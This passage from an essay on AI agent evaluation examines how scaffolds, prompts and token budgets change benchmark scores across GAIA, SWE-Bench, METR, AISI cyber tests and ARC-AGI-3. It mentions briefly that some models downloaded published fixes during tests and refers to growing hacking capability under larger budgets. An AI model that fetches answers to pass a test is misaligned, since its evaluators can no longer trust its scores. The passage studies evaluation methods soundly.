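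One recommendation is to choose beforehand a feature that should make tasks harder, such as the number of steps in an arithmetic problem, and measure how success falls as that feature increases. This could also help separate the causes of a gain. A planning step should help most with long problems, a format repair should recover about the same share of correct answers at every length, and a playbook should help with whichever problems resemble its examples. An evaluator would have to check these predictions for each kind of task.

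### Points are not units of ability

*Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (Haier, 2014) argues that gains in intelligence can't be compared by subtracting one score from another, because intelligence scores are not units like inches or grams. The scale only ranks people against others of their age, so someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% cleverer than someone with 100, and the step from 100 to 103 may not equal the step from 133 to 136. If a student takes a college entrance test while ill and scores higher on a retake when well, the second score is a better estimate of the student's ability, but it is not evidence that the ability has grown.

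Haier proposes using measures with real units, such as reaction times in milliseconds. He concludes that until better measures exist, researchers should not claim to have raised intelligence. That may be too strict, because a trial with a control group and several tests can support a claim that one group improved more than another, even if it cannot measure how much ability was gained.

The tasks in an AI benchmark differ in difficulty, so solving 40 of them instead of 20 does not require twice the ability. A rise from 50% to 60% may consist of easy tasks that the agent had been failing by accident, while a rise from 85% to 95% may include the hardest tasks in the set. METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by converting results into hours of human work, but the conversion still depends on which tasks are included.

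### A ratio for breadth

With that caution in mind, an evaluator can summarise how far a scaffold's benefit extends:

transfer ratio = average gain on untouched test suites / gain on the development suite.

A suite is a set of tasks scored together, and an untouched suite is one the builders did not use while improving the scaffold. Here are two invented scaffolds, with their gains in percentage points.

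| | Gain on the development suite | Gains on four untouched suites | Average untouched gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 20 | 3, 1, 0, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 / 20 = 0.075 |
| Scaffold B | 12 | 10, 11, 9, 12 | 10.5 | 10.5 / 12 = 0.875 |

Anyone who saw only the development suite results would choose scaffold A. But A's gain is largely test-specific, and almost all of it disappears on other tests, while scaffold B's gain is broad and mostly carries over.

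Ceilings can distort the ratio in either direction. If the agent already solved 96% of the tasks in the first two untouched suites, scaffold B could add at most 4 points to each. The average gain would fall to 7.25 and the ratio to 0.60, although B is as good as before. If the development suite is near its ceiling instead, the ratio is too high. A suite on which the agent scores zero can also distort the ratio, because an agent can get much closer to a solution without solving anything. One partial remedy is to count the share of remaining failures that the scaffold removes, so that going from 90% to 95% counts the same as going from 50% to 75%. But treating these gains as equal is a choice, and Haier's objection applies to it as well.

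Noise is often the bigger problem. Suppose each suite has 100 tasks, the agent solves about half of them, and each scaffold gets a single run. If chance affects each result independently, a score has a standard error of 5 points and the difference between two scores has one of about 7. Averaging four gains halves this to 3.5, which gives a 95% range of about 7 points either way. Scaffold A's true average gain could then be anywhere from −5 to 8 points, and B's from 4 to 17. The development gains are less certain, with a range of 14 points either way. B's development gain of 12 could be due to chance, and dividing by it makes little sense when the true gain might be zero. Using twenty-five times as many tasks would shrink these ranges to a fifth. Rerunning the same tasks helps less, because it reduces the noise between runs but not the error from an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

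Selection also adds luck to the scores. If builders try thirty versions of a scaffold and keep the one with the best development score, that score is probably partly due to luck, which makes the ratio too low. Haier describes the reverse case in people, where those chosen for their low scores tend to do better next time whatever happens in between. An agent would probably also improve somewhat on a suite that its builders picked because of one unusually bad run. Testing on fresh tasks from the same suite gives a fairer estimate of the development gain.

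Even an exact ratio measures only the breadth of a gain, not its size. A scaffold that gains 4 points everywhere has a ratio of 1, while one that gains 40 on its development suite and 6 elsewhere has a ratio of 0.15, even though the second helps more on new tasks. The average can also hide uneven gains. Scaffold B would have the same ratio of 0.875 if its gains were 42, 0, 0 and 0. Evaluators therefore need to report the separate gains alongside the ratio.

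### Where the comparison with brain training fails

Because a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, the cause of a change in score is easier to identify for AI agents than for people. Psychologists need control groups because they can't test the same person as both trained and untrained at once. An evaluator can run the same model on the same task with the old scaffold and with the new one. If the scaffold clears its stored notes between runs, the model keeps no memory of the earlier run, so any difference in score must come from the scaffold or chance. The test's answers may have been in the model's training data, but they would then be available under both scaffolds.

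A scaffold is easier to share than a human skill. Each person has to learn the dual n-back memory task from the beginning, whereas anyone with a scaffold's files can copy it at once and often use it with another model. A psychologist can dismiss a skill that works on only one test, because the person will seldom need it again. A playbook for one kind of task may matter more, because one builder can prepare it for thousands of users, and several builders can combine their playbooks into a collection that no person would have time to learn.

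Most importantly, the disappointing results of brain training are no reason to expect gains from scaffolds to be narrow. Brain training was supposed to work by enlarging working memory. A scaffold does not have to enlarge anything inside the model, because it can supply what is missing from outside, as paper and pencil do. Someone who adds two long numbers in their head has to remember every intermediate result, but with paper the job becomes a series of one-digit sums. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that outside aids often change the task instead of amplifying a fixed inner ability. Paper helps with any long sum, so the gain is broad, but the person's memory is no better and the gain disappears when the paper is taken away. The method that brain training research used to test for breadth still applies to scaffolds.

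### Whether the ability belongs to the model

Most people would say that someone who needs paper to add two long numbers can still add. Whether the same goes for a model that needs a scaffold depends on what it means for a model to have a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model "tries" when its output is best explained as directed at the task, which does not require the model to have intentions.

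Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a dark room, but he has not lost the ability. They think prompts and scaffolds affect a model's performance the way lighting affects Kevin's. On their view, a model that fails with one prompt and succeeds with another had the capability all along, and the better prompt only revealed it. This also explains why comparing models with identical prompts can be unfair.

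Success on a test is not enough to show a capability. Kevin might have memorised the labels on every vase in the test, or he might be sorting the vases by condition when the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. A model might give the right answer to 23 plus 34 because the prompt told it to answer 57 to everything. Harding and Sharadin propose a two-part check: the answer should change after a relevant change to the question, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same after an irrelevant one, such as writing "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 to everything fails the first part.

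On Harding and Sharadin's account, the repaired output format is clearly a background condition, since the model was producing correct answers before the repair. A planning step is also a background condition if the model does the planning. Harding and Sharadin say something similar about chain-of-thought prompting, which they think makes a model more likely to succeed when it tries.

A playbook is a harder case. If it contains the answers, a small change to the task will expose it. But if it sets out a complete method for one kind of break-in and the model fills in the details of each new target, the output will respond to the relevant changes and ignore the irrelevant ones, so the model will pass the check. We could say that the model is breaking into computers or that it is following the playbook. By Harding and Sharadin's own reasoning, we should choose between these explanations by finding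 cases where they predict different results. Here, that means testing whether the model's performance transfers to targets that the playbook does not cover.

Another difficulty, which the account acknowledges, is that it must define the model before it can treat everything else as background. It counts the weights and architecture as the model, and treats even the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities as background. But it calls this choice largely conventional, and suggests that whatever evaluators hold constant in every test may as well count as part of the model. It also suggests that a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model, but gives no threshold for complexity. Today's agents commonly use tools and memory and call the model many times, so the same scaffold could count as background or as part of a new model. Fine-tuning also creates a new model on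 this account, though if very little of it is enough to produce an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

Voudouris and colleagues draw the line between a system and its conditions differently. They describe capabilities as dispositions of a particular thing, like the fragility of a glass, which is a matter of what would happen if something struck it. A glass in a padded box is as fragile as ever, but the glass and box together are less fragile. In the same way, a model with tools has different capabilities from the model alone, and evaluators should say which they have measured. This argument challenges the idea that scaffolds are mere background conditions, like lighting, more than it challenges Harding and Sharadin's whole theory. Voudouris and colleagues cite Harding and Sharadin in support of specifying what has the capability. They also ask for tests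 under more than one set of favourable conditions, because a single success does not show how performance falls as tasks become harder. Their own boundary is not fixed either, since elsewhere in the paper they list the availability of tools among the conditions an evaluator might vary.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook its owner reliably consults can serve as memory and should count as part of the owner's mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this view to agents, noting that the larger system may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed file store is a different cognitive system, as long as it consults the files. A model that answers from its training without using its notes gains nothing from them. Evaluators can easily check whether a model uses its notes by removing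 or altering them and seeing whether the result changes.

Deciding what is inside the system is harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system has stored from help it receives at the time. A playbook that an evaluator pastes into the prompt is help. If the agent wrote the same playbook during earlier tasks and kept it in its memory, the system has learned something, even though the model has the same weights and reads the same words in both cases.

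None of these accounts gives a single correct boundary. A dangerous-capability evaluation often doesn't need one, because a model that succeeds only with certain tools and notes is still alarming if someone who wanted to cause harm could get them.

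## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

In 2026 several teams ran the same models in different scaffolds on the same tasks. Some found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, while others found that the effect was barely distinguishable from the variation between runs of the same scaffold.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop, which alternates thoughts and actions. In the second, the model acted as planner, actor and rater, and the rater could ask for revisions. In the third, called plan-then-execute, the model wrote a plan without tools and then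 carried it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures leave out runs that a software fault interrupted, and the last counts them as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 (harder) | Level 2, interrupted runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
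| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus had the largest gap, answering 84% of the harder Level 2 questions correctly as planner, actor and rater, and 56% in the ReAct loop. Starace had predicted, before collecting any data, that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held at Level 1 but not at Level 2, where Opus, the strongest of the three, depended on its scaffold the most.

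The 28-point gap is hard to attribute to the design of the loop because the scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, the other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, helped Opus about equally, and both did much better than ReAct. Their advantage may come as much from the search tool as from planning. The clearest effect of the loop itself was to lower performance. Haiku answered only 23% of the Level 1 questions correctly in the plan-then-execute scaffold, clearly fewer than in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which had the same tools.

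Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which they think at length before answering, to keep costs down. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may have partly made up for this, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use.

Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The software fault mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong answers understates these scaffolds' accuracy, but leaving them out may overstate it if the questions that triggered the fault were harder than average. The real gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

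### Commercial scaffolds against general ones

METR measures time horizons mostly with two general scaffolds, a ReAct loop and Triframe. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose each action and others rate the proposals. Some readers suspected that these scaffolds understate what models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into their own coding products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

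Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks are in the test. The evaluator repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates both scaffolds' time horizons each time. A reliably better scaffold would win in nearly every sample, while two equally good scaffolds would each win in about half, as Claude Code and ReAct did. Triframe beat Codex in roughly 85% of samples, which weakly suggests that Codex was worse, but the usual standard of significance would require about 97.5%.

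These percentages are not success rates, and they do not measure the size of the difference between scaffolds. Two scaffolds of unequal quality could also come out near 50% if the data were noisy enough. METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold makes no huge difference to these models' time horizons.

METR checked whether it had handicapped the commercial scaffolds. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR also rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. The lack of a user is a harder handicap to remove, because people usually work alongside these products. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of its runs by offering further help to a user who was not there. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each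 product with the general scaffold that seemed to suit its model better.

### A scaffold's share of the variance

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) corrected a popular benchmark in which agents repair or extend real software projects and hidden tests check the result. They then ran three models with downloadable weights on all 642 tasks, using each model in three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks each combination of model and scaffold solved.

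| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The researchers divided the variance in the 5,778 results, a measure of how much they differ, among its possible sources. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was specific to a single run at a single task, which includes luck.

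All three models solved most of the tasks, so their success rates differed too little for the choice of model to explain much of the variance in outcomes. This doesn't show that the choice of model hardly matters. If the models had solved 95%, 60% and 30% of the tasks, the variance among their success rates would have been 0.071. The total variance of pass-or-fail outcomes is p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, which gives 0.236 for these rates. The model's share would then be 0.071 / 0.236, or about 30%.

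The scaffold's share of the variance is also easy to misread, because a small share can still matter. If a model solves 45% of tasks in one scaffold and 55% in another, the choice of scaffold explains only 1% of the variance, but the ten-point difference could move the model past a safety threshold. In this experiment, there were also few failures for a better scaffold to prevent. Inkling, which had the most room to improve, solved 7.5 percentage points more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi. It solved 32 of the 51 hardest tasks in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

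### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task for each combination, so luck could explain some of the differences they found. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the effect of luck by rerunning the same agents with nothing changed. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repair tasks. They cut off internet access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts in early runs.

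No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. It did not ask the model to continue when a response reached the length limit, which ended 34 attempts, 33 of them in failure. This looks like one of METR's spurious failures, although the improvement from raising the limit on the affected tasks could still be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks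 and by less than 2 on the rest. A ranking of scaffolds with one model therefore poorly predicts their ranking with another.

In one of their smaller checks, Liu and Han switched off reasoning, as Starace did. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent and slightly higher in the two richer scaffolds. This fits the idea that a scaffold can replace some of the model's own reasoning, but the 11-point drop is only five of 45 tasks.

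### Scaffolds change the cost more than the success rate

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of these differences were too small to rule out chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000.

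That ratio probably overstates the difference in cost. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the scaffolds may count tokens differently. An agent also sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have just processed. When Liu and Han priced their runs at the providers' rates, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With that model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and the extra spending brought no detectable improvement.

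A simple scaffold can use more tokens than a complex one. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, because the model took about 141 steps in it and 104 in Claude Code.

Even when two scaffolds have equal success rates, their costs matter to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Someone with a fixed budget can make three times as many attempts with a scaffold that costs a third as much per attempt, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

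### Do stronger models gain less?

Before Starace's experiment, coding results had suggested that scaffolds matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. OpenHands, a scaffold with many features, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. Another scaffold, SWE-agent, saw its lead over mini-SWE-agent fall from 9.6 points to 4.1.

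A stronger model leaves fewer failures for a scaffold to prevent, but that explains only part of the decline, because the share of failures prevented also fell. OpenHands had 29% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent with the older model and 16% fewer with the newer one. Guo and colleagues found a similar narrowing in published scores, which ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Both comparisons use results from different teams, which may have put more effort into some entries than others. None of the models is newer than 2025.

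Hu and colleagues also ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models themselves. On 300 repair tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with Qwen3.7-Max, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest gained 0.6 points. Weak models may be unable to use a complicated scaffold, and strong ones may not need it.

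On more open-ended work the trend reversed. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch by studying how the original behaves. Only the strongest models reliably did better in OpenCode, with Qwen3.7-Max gaining 8.8 points. That agrees with Starace's finding for Opus on the harder GAIA questions, although Hu and colleagues had also switched off reasoning. A model's strength alone does not determine how much it gains from a scaffold. The gain may be largest on tasks the model can almost do, which are harder tasks when the model is stronger.

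Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. For Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, file tools raised the score by 4.6 points, while a feature that shortened the agent's record of its earlier work lowered it by 4.9. The largest gain, 5.9 points, came from a set of assistants for studying the original program, comparing its output with the copy's and checking the final submission. Assistants built around general stages of software development lowered the score. The successful assistants were closely suited to ProgramBench's tasks, and they tested these features only on that benchmark, so the gain could be largely specific to it.

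### The wording of the task

Changing the scaffold usually changes the prompt too, so most of these experiments cannot separate the effects of the scaffold from those of the prompt. Vats and Golev came closest to holding the wording constant, giving all three scaffolds nearly the same general instructions, including the same advice on debugging and testing. This may be one reason the success rates were so similar, and the scaffolds might have differed more with their own prompts.

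Dan and colleagues report that their engineers found task instructions that left out something the hidden tests checked. In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. A hidden test required the name "Sample" rather than "Sample.app", but the instructions left this out, so agents that kept the ending failed. In one group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every agent had failed the same 18 tasks before the repairs. Afterwards, all the frontier systems solved 15 of those 18. The new wording supplied information that any solver would have needed, so the improvement shows that the old test was faulty and gives little evidence about how sensitive models are to phrasing.

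The effect of rewording a task can depend on the scaffold, even when the meaning stays the same. Liu and Han cite a study that found that which model coped best with reworded tasks depended on whether the agents ran in mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode. An evaluator therefore cannot measure the benefit of a better prompt in one scaffold and add it to the score from another.

### How much the model may spend

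In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), isolated the effect of the inference budget. They kept one ReAct-style scaffold and let six models use far more tokens than usual. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the budget that published tests normally allow.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
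|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but a much larger one still made almost no difference.

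The models could also submit up to 999 answers in a run, and on the pass-or-fail tests the researchers counted a run as a success if any answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, these extra attempts added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 with feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right. Whether such feedback is available outside the test depends on the task. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not know for weeks.

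Larger token budgets have substantially raised success rates in hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments, run with the security company Irregular, in which recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which many individuals could afford.

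AISI's summer follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, converted such results into time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI elsewhere gives 12 hours as the length of the longest task in its suite. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The limit also affects the apparent pace of progress, with the trend over the preceding year about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

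How much of a token budget a model can use depends partly on the scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's scaffold summarised earlier work to let long runs continue. Without these summaries, a model could not have used most of the 50 million tokens in a single attempt. AISI says it cannot precisely separate the contributions of budget and scaffold. But older models gained less from the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a large budget must belong partly to the model.

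### Why the estimates differ

When two scaffolds both work properly and have similar tools, a current model's software repair scores in them are usually within a few points of each other. Most very large gaps have a more specific cause.

A broken connection between scaffold and test can produce the largest gap of all. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 in the OpenClaw scaffold on 350 software repairs. It solved 19.3% with a bare connection to the test and 71.2% with a complete one. The scoring software could not apply 69% of the changes submitted through the bare connection. A researcher who saw only the two scores might have mistaken the difference for a large improvement in programming ability.

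A gap between scaffolds also looks larger when the weaker one is poor. Zheng and colleagues compared seven scaffolds, which scored between 62.9% and 73.1% with GLM 5.1. The two lowest scores came from GenericAgent and a scaffold derived from it, and without them the range shrinks from 10.2 points to 4.4. The gaps of 34 to 48 points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence of how much scaffolds matter, are between a scaffold made for software repair and a general-purpose one.

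Two good scaffolds can suit different models. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared a general scaffold with scaffolds associated with particular model families, on the same 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its associated scaffold than in the general one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower. Averaging over many models can hide such effects, and readers of a test on only one model might wrongly assume that the effect applies to all models.

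The type of task matters because a scaffold can help only where the model is missing something. Repairing a known bug often means changing a few files, and a command line may be enough for that. A GAIA question may depend on finding the right web page, so a better search tool can determine whether the model finds an answer. The longest hacking tasks require many millions of tokens, so features that keep a long run going matter more. A comparison under a tight token limit may penalise whichever scaffold uses more tokens per step, even if that scaffold would do better with a higher limit.

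Variation between runs explains many of the small differences. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by as much as 6 points. In their own second run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant gap for that run alone. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. They calculate that a test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, while one with 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

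More detailed scoring may reduce this noise. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the work of junior investment bankers and graded each result on about 150 criteria. Even with only 100 tasks, each model's average score had a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points across three runs.

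## Tests on tasks the scaffold's builders had not seen

To find out whether the work that went into a scaffold would help on other tasks, someone has to run the scaffold on held-out tasks. Comparing finished scaffolds can't show this. METR ran a held-out test in 2024 to estimate how much more capable a model might become after an evaluation if someone kept improving its prompts, tools and training.

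### GPT-4 on 195 held-out tasks

METR collected 195 tasks of 12 kinds, including repairing servers, building small web services, answering GAIA questions and making rough numerical estimates. It had used none of them while developing its agents. It then compared the effect of its own scaffold work with that of OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

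| Version of GPT-4 | METR's scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Basic: a command line and Python | 5% (±2) |
| After post-training (June 2023) | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| After post-training (June 2023) | Most elaborate | 38% (±6) |

The most elaborate scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and reading images. At each step, the model also proposed eight actions, and the scaffold took the one scored highest by a second model trained on about 9,000 human ratings. Together these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If we treat the two scores as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable through scaffolding once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent.

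The figure for post-training may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also left out some kinds of task on which a newer GPT-4 agent had solved nothing, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. A transfer ratio can't be calculated from the experiment, because METR reported only held-out scores and not the gain on development tasks.

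Later work has found much larger gains on unseen tasks, mostly where the starting scaffold lacked something that METR's basic scaffold may already have had. The best-documented gains are on a set of computer games.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, describes 135 small games with no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that the games differed, they tested whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate programs. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it on first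 sight.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps another 55 for its competition and 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models. Testing these models necessarily sends the game screens to their developers' servers.

An agent gets a score for each level it completes:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the agent needed)²

The ratio inside the brackets cannot exceed 1.15. Later levels count for more, so in a game of five levels the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as a person, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as a person on each of those levels, it scores 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

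Because of the squaring, a scaffold that halves the number of actions can quadruple the score without completing any more levels. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that two scaffolds ran the same Gemini model on the public games. One completed 64 levels and scored 20.5%, while the other completed 70 and scored 8.25%. On the levels they completed, the first used about 1.5 times as many actions as a person, and the second used about 15 times as many. A large gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be a gain in efficiency more than in the range of games an agent can solve.

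### Two kinds of overfitting

The Foundation wanted its official scores to exclude two kinds of preparation. The first, which it calls task-specific overfitting, is training a model or building a scaffold with knowledge of the public games, then testing it on those same games. To show how far this can go, the Foundation released a scaffold that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public set.

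Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as training a model on thousands of similar games or writing strategies for this type of game into a scaffold. Testing on private games exposes overfitting to particular games but not domain-specific overfitting, because the private games are ARC-AGI-3 games too and the same preparation helps with them.

At launch in March 2026, every model on the official leaderboard therefore got the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%.

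The Foundation says it uses this minimal set-up to measure the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into preparing it. The people who set the human baseline had no strategy briefing or external tools. A common interface also lets people compare models from different companies. Critics thought the rule was too strict. In the forum post *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called a scaffold the obvious next step on this kind of problem and compared refusing to allow one to forbidding chain-of-thought.

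### One success and one failure on unseen games

The Foundation also had experimental evidence for its policy. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the scaffolds on the whole public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. One scaffold, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. It solved all three development games in about as many actions as people need. The paper gives results for two other games, both with Opus 4.6.

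| Game | Among the three development games? | Score without a scaffold | Score with the Duke scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | No | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Foundation calls this clear evidence that the performance of specially engineered scaffolds on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* accepts this interpretation and describes the first game as a "known environment".

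But TR87 is not one of the three games the scaffold was built on. If the researchers had no access to the rest of the set, both games in the table were new to them, and the scaffold transferred almost perfectly to one and not at all to the other. That is patchy transfer rather than none. The Foundation may have better evidence, since it mentions an extreme split between results on the two sets of games, but the paper gives no scores for the development games to compare with these two and doesn't explain how the variant differed from the ordinary TR87.

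The Duke team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, dated 13 March 2026, provides similar evidence. It lists a score of 50.2% over all 25 public games. Each game contributes at most 4 points to that average, so the three development games account for at most 12, and the agent must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. The score is self-reported, and the team may have known some of those 22 games by then.

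*PRO-LONG* (2026) separated the effect of the game log from that of the other tools. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-3 as a coding agent with a complete, searchable log of the game, 18 points more than the same agent without the log. Extra features such as note-writing tools added little. The log also raised scores by a factor of up to 2.2 on NetHack, a 1980s dungeon game that has little in common with ARC's puzzles. So at least part of the gain extended beyond the test that prompted the log, though only to another game.

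### Why near-perfect public scores prove little

By July 2026, several entries on the community leaderboard had reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. Most of these agents write a program that imitates the game, check its predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such scaffold, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema does not change the models' weights. Their 99% comes from running Claude Opus 4.8 first, rerunning every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and keeping the better result for each game. Retrying only the low-scoring games in this way raises the average even if the second model is no better.

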